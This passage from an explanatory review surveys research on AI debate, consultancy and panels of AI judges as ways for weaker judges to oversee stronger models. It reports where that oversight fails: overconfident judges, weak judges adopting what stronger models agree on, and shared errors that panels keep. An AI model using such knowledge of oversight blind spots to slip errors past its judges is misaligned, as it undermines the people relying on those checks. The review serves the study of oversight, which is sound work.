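3. The debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds, usually three.
4. The judge picks an answer again and states a new confidence.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer. The experimenter assigns it the correct answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

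The judge's last step is to weigh its prior belief against the argument. The prior covers what the judge already thought about the question and how often such a consultant is right. A capable model can write a good case for a true answer or a false one, so a good case may have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A judge that changes its belief to match how impressive the argument is makes a non-regressive prediction. Debate makes this mistake harder to make by putting a rival case next to the first one, but the judge still has to decide how strongly the difference between the two cases supports either answer.

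### Both debaters expect to win

The debaters' own confidence is a poor guide for the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions, with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. In one version, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so their average should be 50% at every stage, whoever is ahead.

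| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The models wrote their opening speeches without seeing their opponent's. A good speech is little evidence of victory when the opponent can write an equally good one, so the models' confidence at the opening looks like base-rate neglect. Telling them the base rate corrected their average confidence at first, but it still rose during the debate. Even when the average was correct, individual models erred in both directions. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself a 36% chance of winning and GPT-4o mini gave itself 57%, while o3-mini answered 50% every time.

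In 35% of the debates between copies that were not told the odds, both sides ended up putting their chance of winning above 75%. College debaters in an earlier study also overrated their chances, putting them at 65% on average. The models date from early 2025 or before. The prompt also described the number as a bet in dollars, so some answers may be stakes instead of probabilities.

### How people revise

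In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The table adds the Brier score a judge would get by always stating a confidence equal to the group's accuracy.

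| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Brier score with constant confidence | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

Debate improved both accuracy and confidence. Consultancy hardly changed accuracy, so almost all of the damage it did to the Brier score came from misplaced confidence. But even after a debate, the judges would have scored better by answering "70% sure" every time. The argument about parabolas used for AI forecasts also applies here, so the best correction would move each confidence more than halfway towards 70%.

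In 223 consultancy sessions, the consultant made a one-sided case against the judge's first answer, which had been right in 140 sessions and wrong in 83. Judges who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time, and judges who had been right switched to the wrong one 51% of the time. A switch was therefore weak evidence that the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Because the prior odds against the consultant were higher, at about 1.7 to 1, more than half of the switches (71 of 133) were from a right answer to a wrong one.

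The comparison between debate and consultancy is not entirely fair. The 51 debate judges had already taken part in the consultancy sessions, so they had more practice, and Rahman and colleagues had selected them partly for their thoughtful engagement in those sessions. The change from before to after a debate is better evidence than the gap between the two methods.

#### Confirmation bias

Real evaluators usually know that the system they are checking is right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reproduced this situation by telling people that GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so an evaluator who always agreed with it would be right just as often. Evaluators should overrule it only when the evidence against its answer has a likelihood ratio above 3. Deferring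 to the model can therefore be a correct use of the base rate.

The evaluators' search for evidence was a bigger problem. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. If people mostly look for support, and find it for both right and wrong answers, then finding it should hardly change their confidence. In the first study, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

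### Human and AI judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed the same kind of debate to people and to AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject, and the false statements fitted that belief.

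Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but stayed about the same after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy before the debate was below chance, which makes debate look more effective than it was. Judges who dropped a misleading belief and then guessed at random would average 50%, so just over half of the gain required no understanding of the arguments. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance.

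The judges' confidence was informative but too high. Filtering by confidence raises accuracy, as Carro and colleagues report, but human judges who said they were at least 85% confident after a debate were right only 75% of the time.

The AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows how accurate six of them were when the prompt gave them no starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
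|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly larger than chance would produce. The contrast in the paper's title is about how much judges improved, not how accurate they were, since every judge except Gemma ended far above the humans' 57.6% accuracy. These models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate had little to add.

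To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% for those with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one. Judges who agree about what an argument shows should move in the same direction, whatever they believed beforehand. Instead, the same debates moved each group further towards its own belief, as in confirmation bias. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

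But the prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. They also note that no subject experts checked the statements, that the commercial judges were not much weaker than the debaters, and that the questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning.

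### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more favourable result. A proposer model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its answer. A critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

The table shows the gain from adding the critic, in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

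| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. Because the two conditions were always present or absent together, these five pairs cannot show which matters more.

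Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. It reduced the rate at which the successful judges approved them by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. The critic's first message was enough, as these judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the later rebuttals.

#### Reconciling the two results

In both papers, debate helped some AI judges and not others, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. The remaining differences have at least two plausible causes.

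One factor is whether the judge can check the arguments. A judge can work through a program using the critic's counterexample, or check a proposed rule against the puzzle. But it cannot check a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft from the debate alone, so it has to rely on what it already believes or on how convincing the speaker sounds.

The other factor is whether the critic is free to agree. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection alone, before the judge reads the reasons, has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the answer being wrong. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, an opponent attacked every statement, true or false, so an objection alone was no evidence that a statement was false.

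A third experiment fits this account. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which exactly one of two stronger models was right. The weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, scored 19.6% without help. They scored 49.2% after a debate with fixed positions, no better than choosing between the two answers at random, and 57.0% when they read the two models' separate explanations instead.

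This reconciliation is a conjecture, because Carro and colleagues did not measure whether the debater was better than each judge at recognising true statements. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their test of when debate helps does not transfer neatly to debates with assigned positions.

### How evidence counts twice

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, and one output contains a suspicious passage with a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the first judge correctly answers 50%:

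1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%

A second judge reads the same passage and also receives the first judge's report. If it treats the report as a new piece of evidence of the same strength, it counts the passage twice:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or 90%

A third judge who repeats the mistake reaches 98.8%. All three judges are relying on the same passage, although each step looks like independent confirmation. The first judge's report deserves extra weight only if that judge noticed something the second did not.

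The second judge can also count the base rate twice, as can happen with a judge's flags. If it receives only the first judge's 50%, treats that as neutral evidence and starts again from the base rate of 10%, it answers 10%, and the suspicious passage has no effect. To avoid both mistakes, the second judge needs information about what the first judge's number already includes.

#### Adopting a consensus

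Jiang and colleagues measured how readily a weak judge accepts a conclusion from stronger models. They propose replacing debate with a method in which the two stronger models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the weak judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%, but the judges contributed almost nothing to it. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%. When the two models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never caught it. The experiment also left out questions on which both models started with the same wrong answer, where a shared error would pass without discussion.

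The judge could not have told from the models' stated confidence when they had abandoned a right answer. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25% and calculated Brier scores. The scores imply that GLM-4.6 reported high confidence at least 93% of the time when it kept a right answer, and at least 95% of the time when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

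### Why panels keep shared errors

Each judge's error has a shared part, which is common to all the judges, and an individual part. Suppose each part is typically 6 points. A single judge's typical error is then √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. Averaging nine judges' scores reduces the individual part to a third, or 2 points, but does not change the shared part, so the typical error is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 points. Adding more judges cannot reduce the typical error below 6 points, just as repeated scoring by one judge cannot remove that judge's consistent errors.

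A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

In the example the correlation is 0.5, so nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result for nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and their nine votes were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

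Readers are most likely to be overconfident in unanimous verdicts. In Kohli's data, a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if nine judges with these error rates made their errors independently.

Human annotators did better by the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so an error that most people share would not count as an error. The comparison may therefore overstate how independent the human annotators are.

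Using more accurate judges does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of pairs of answers from a standard benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding eight other judges, five of them much weaker, raised this to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

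Hossain and colleagues also measured double counting by the people who analyse the votes. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, which a careless analyst may treat as 1,000 independent observations. In the worst of four categories of question, this mistake produced a statistically significant result in 28% of samples where a correct test did not. The conclusion was true, since one set of answers was better, but the votes were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

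#### A bias that people may not share

Errors that AI judges share with each other, but not with people, are the hardest to detect from inside a panel. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested for such a bias. The 25 models filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and then 151 people and a panel of three AI judges rated samples of the models' writing.

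For "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The judges came from three developers, and none rated its own developer's models. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the result. Agreement among the three judges would not have revealed this shared bias, because it measures only how the judges differ from each other.

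Contreras calls this shared component suggestive, not established, and the difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04). Correcting for measurement noise raises the correlation of 0.18 to 0.26, which still leaves a gap between the two.

The same correction nearly removes another apparent bias. The AI judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the number of words it produced, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so their corrected correlation is 0.44 ÷ √0.31, or about 0.79. People seem to respond to length almost as strongly as AI judges do, but less consistently.

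#### Discussion within a panel

Letting judges discuss a case can add to the problem, because each may treat the others' votes as new evidence although all have read the same debate. Carro and colleagues ran panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority changed 54% of the time and the majority 5%. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%.

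Minority judges with a true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 18% of the time, so the majority's influence did not come from being right. In panels of different models this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the difference in models may not explain these results. The judges exchanged reasons as well as votes, so their conformity does not prove double counting.

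Human groups gained most when members voted separately after the debate, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Increasing AI panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

### Which links have been measured

The argument that oversight inherits the error is a chain, and its links do not all have the same support.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
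| AI forecasters and judges give answers too extreme for their evidence | Measured, for some models and tasks |
| People give a one-sided AI argument too much weight | Measured, with GPT-4o as the consultant |
| A weak AI judge adopts what stronger models agree on | Measured, in 605 of 607 cases |
| AI judges share errors, which a panel then keeps | Measured, on several datasets |
| A second judge counts the first judge's evidence again | Inferred from conformity in panels |
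| A non-regressive prediction survives to the final decision | Inferred from the other links |

Judges may plausibly inherit the error, because a judge that adopts nearly every agreed answer will also adopt those that rest on overrated evidence. But the experiments on adoption used questions with a right answer, not probabilities. A judge could accept an AI system's view that an event is likely and still lower its probability from 95% to 85%. None of these experiments tested directly whether the error passes from an AI system to a judge. That would require giving the system a known base rate and evidence of known strength, passing its answer to a judge, and comparing the judge's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives.
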